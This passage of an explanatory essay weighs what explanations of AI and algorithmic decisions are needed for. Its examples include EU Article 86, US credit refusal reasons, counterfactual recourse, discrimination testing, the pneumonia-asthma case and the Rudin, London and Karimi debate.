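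It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026, so for now the GDPR gives people a firmer right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk. It did not amend or postpone Article 86, so the article formally applies even though the classification rules it relies on do not yet apply. Systems already in use before the 2027 date will generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

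### Changing one's position before the next decision

A rejected loan applicant may accept the decision and want to know what to do before applying again. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's rule that it is insufficient to say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, adds in its official commentary that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. But a lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against someone. For example, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* says a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying the period was too short.

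In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a circular on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty remains in the regulation, and the commentary contains no exception for complex models.

Reasons that meet this standard can still be poor advice. The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the main reasons for a refusal under a scoring system. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 90.

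| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 40 | 60 |
| Payment history | 12 | 30 | 28 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 | 108 |

The first method identifies payment history as the main reason, since the applicant is 18 points short there, while the second identifies income, where she is 25 points short. Both answers are acceptable, and they differ because the methods use different baselines, as Shapley values do. But the lender would still refuse her if she made up only one of these shortfalls, because raising her payment history to 30 points would bring her total to 80, and raising her income to 60 points would bring it to 87. To plan her next application, she needs to know which changes, alone or together, would bring her total to 90.

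Even that may mislead her, because changing one thing in her life changes others. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera gave an example in 2021. A bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000 (salary plus five times savings), which is $25,000 below the threshold. A counterfactual explanation that changes only salary would put the salary she needs at $100,000. But people who earn more also save more, and in the example each extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents to savings. A salary of $85,000 would therefore be enough, because the extra $10,000 adds $3,000 to her savings and $10,000 + 5 × $3,000 = $25,000 to the total.

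Knowing which factors the decision depended on is necessary for this purpose but not sufficient. The applicant still lacks a causal account of her own finances. The causal chain inside the bank's model would add nothing, since she already has its whole formula. She also needs the bank to keep the same model until she reapplies.

### Finding discrimination

Evidence of dependence is enough to show that a model treats people differently because of their race or sex. Karvonen and Marks showed this by swapping the names on résumés, and their finding would hold even if nobody learned how the names affected the model's decisions. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a model that seems unbiased in a simple test may show bias in a realistic one.

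Some discrimination claims require only an association, such as a link between ethnicity and credit refusals that the use of postcodes can create. US credit regulation long recognised such claims through an "effects test". According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule published in April 2026 removes that test from Regulation B on 21 July. The Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May to challenge the rule. If the rule stands, applicants who can show only that refusals are more common in their group will no longer have a claim under this regulation, and evidence that a decision depended on ethnicity will matter more.

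Neither kind of evidence settles whether a difference is justified. If a lender says it uses postcodes because they help predict default, a court or regulator has to ask whether that is true, and whether a factor less closely tied to ethnicity would work as well. Answering those questions requires evidence about borrowers, which cannot be found by examining the model.

### Correcting the model

If the hospital learns that relatives' notes affect urgency, it can delete them before the model reads the letters. It doesn't need to know the causal chain to do this, but deletion may not fix the problem well. Some notes report new symptoms, which the model could then miss, and the model might still respond in the same way when the family doctor writes that the relatives are worried.

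Knowing that a factor matters also doesn't show whether it should. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One learned from past records that asthma *lowered* the risk. Doctors recognised that this was because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have put those patients in danger. To see the problem, the doctors needed to know only that asthma lowered the prediction and what they already knew about intensive care.

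An earlier neural network for the same task was more accurate than the simpler models of its time, but the researchers judged it too risky to use. Although they could have fixed the asthma problem, they worried that the network might contain similar problems that nobody had found. Dependence tests are good at confirming a suspected fault, but they provide much weaker evidence that no others remain.

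Partial knowledge of a model's internals sometimes helps. Karvonen and Marks found directions in the models' activations that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models ran. The gaps in interview recommendations between racial and gender groups then usually fell below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5. The researchers had to find where the models represented these attributes, but not trace the steps from a name to a decision.

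Preventing a fault in the next model is harder, because it requires knowing which part of training produced it. Anthropic retrained a copy of Mythos 5 with extra exercises and found less biased reasoning. This was another test of dependence, but it changed the training instead of the letter. Without knowing the root cause, the company can't be sure which other exercises would have the same effect, or whether the tendency will return in a different form.

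### Predicting the model in new situations

A removal test is least informative about cases unlike those the auditor tested. Suppose deleting the note changes the decision for a 75-year-old with a mild fever, and the hospital wants to extend the model to children. The test gives the hospital almost no basis for predicting whether notes from worried parents will matter. If the hospital knew that the network multiplied a "family concern" signal by a "frail patient" signal, it could predict that notes would rarely matter for healthy children.

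For this purpose, understanding the mechanism would be valuable if it came with an account of when the mechanism operates. A graph of the steps behind one answer does not provide that. Without such an account, the hospital's only safe option is to test the model on children's referrals before using it for them.

### Four views of what is needed

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that an explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which. If they always agreed, there would be no need for the opaque model. A short list of rules or a table of points is its own explanation, so anyone can check how it reached a decision. Rudin cites Glenn Rodríguez,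 a prisoner with a nearly perfect record. A parole board denied him release after an error in calculating his score from COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending. With a readable model, he could have found the mistake and shown what his score should have been.

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model. A removal test runs the original model, so its result is correct for the change it makes. But Rudin could fairly reply that a readable model also lets people work out the effects of changes that nobody tested.

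Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the use of opaque systems in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without being sure how it works. They rely on these drugs because studies show that they help. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on an explanation can favour a convincing story over a treatment that works. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such heartbeats are a warning sign. In a large trial, more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo. London argues that regulators should allow an AI system only for the specific tasks on which careful testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable.

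Karimi (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, takes almost the opposite view in *Position*. Karimi argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the system's true causal model, which would settle the matter. A structural causal model lists the variables, gives an equation for how each one depends on its causes, and assigns probabilities to the background conditions. Anyone who had the true model could calculate what the data look like, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Karimi sorts the questions people ask about AI into six types along these lines, and offers proofs that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary to answer all of them completely and accurately.

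The proof of necessity is weaker than it sounds. Karimi defines a complete and accurate answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model answers at least one of the six questions incorrectly, but that question need not be *CK's*. Karimi presents the result as an ideal, comparable to the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers can rarely build but can use to measure progress. This use is reasonable because, without an agreed target, there is no principled way to say which of two explanations is better. Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough to detect biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge someone needs depends on their purpose.

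The fourth view is that tested dependence is enough of an explanation for most purposes. Wachter and colleagues came close to it when they argued that people can understand, contest and change decisions without following a model's internal logic. The best argument for this view is that claims of dependence are easy to check. An auditor who says that the note changed the decision can show both runs to anyone who doubts it. Claims about mechanisms are harder to settle, since several mechanisms may fit the same network equally well. This view is also closer to Karimi's than it first appears. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, its layers are the variables of a causal model and its weights determine the equations. An auditor who can run the network can therefore find out what it would have decided for any letter, without understanding any of its layers. The auditor still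 lacks a description in terms that people use, and a causal model of the patients themselves.

### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate, and for data in tables the evidence largely supports this view. Using records from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues found three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 items of information. However, both were right only about two thirds of the time, and a simple model can more easily match a complex one when nothing predicts the outcome well.

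The pneumonia study is a better test, because the predictions were good. Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus some for pairs of factors, so a doctor can inspect every part. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. In a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the best opaque one both scored 78%.

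Images and text are different, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built an image classifier that supports its answer by showing similar parts of training pictures. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), they report that it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy in identifying birds. People can see which parts the network matched, but not how it measured their similarity. No readable model can interpret a letter nearly as well as an LLM. The hospital could have an LLM extract the temperature, age and symptoms, and then apply a table of points to them. People could then read the decision rule. The extraction would remain opaque, but a clerk could check the extracted facts against the letter.

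Readable models also help people less than one might expect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had more information to take in. A hospital with tabular data still has a strong reason to use a readable model, which may be just as accurate and lets experts find faults like the one with asthma. But readable models aren't yet a complete alternative for a hospital that needs a model to read letters.

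### Does dependence carry over to new situations?

When a hospital starts using a network on a different ward, the weights stay the same, and anything an auditor has shown about a particular letter remains true of that letter. But the new ward sends different letters, and a factor's effect can change with the rest of the text, as it did for the names on Karvonen and Marks's résumés and for the reminder to Mythos 5. The size of an effect in one context can therefore be a poor guide to its size in another.

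Karimi argues that causal explanations would do better. A change in circumstances usually alters only one mechanism, so an explanation based on mechanisms should remain largely valid. On a new ward, for example, relatives might write more often, but a high temperature would still be a sign of infection. This is plausible, but Karimi gives no data for it.

The nearest evidence comes from *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), in which Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared models that used only likely causes of an outcome with models that used every available feature. They tested the models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, using places or groups that were not in the training data. The models with all the features were more accurate on every task, and the causal models lost at least as much accuracy in the new settings. The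 study concerns predictions rather than explanations, and the researchers used their own judgment to decide which features were causes. Still, the results count against assuming that causal knowledge brings robustness in practice.

The tested reliability that London relies on does not automatically carry over to a new setting either. Many American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The company reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76–83% of the time. When Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it at the University of Michigan's hospital, the figure was 63%, where chance would give 50%. London's rule is that regulators should approve a system only for tasks on which it has been validated, which would cover this case if "task" included the place and the patients. It makes sense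 to apply the same rule to findings about which factors a decision depended on.

### Is a person owed reasons, or only a correct decision?

Better experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns what people are entitled to. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation, argues that people who don't know why an algorithm decided against them cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. The Court of Justice reasons similarly, treating the right to an explanation mainly as a means of using the right to contest. On this argument, people need reasons because the decision might be wrong. Someone who shares London's view could reply that a patient would prefer a correct but unexplained diagnosis to a well-explained wrong one, and that hospitals might save more lives by spending money on accuracy instead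 of explanations.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need to understand the rules institutions apply to them so that they can plan their lives and speak up for their interests. If a bank correctly refuses an applicant but does not explain why, the applicant still cannot do this.

Which side has the better case depends partly on whether anyone can find out that a decision was wrong. If the hospital marks a referral routine and the patient turns out to be seriously ill, the mistake usually comes to light, and over many patients the hospital can measure how reliable the model is. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can measure its errors only among the borrowers it accepted. In lending, therefore, tested reliability cannot fully replace an explanation. A refused applicant may be the only person able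 to discover the error, by spotting a false entry or an irrelevant factor. Knowing that her postcode counted against her would be enough for her to challenge the refusal. The lender would then have to justify counting it, which even a complete account of how the model works could not do.
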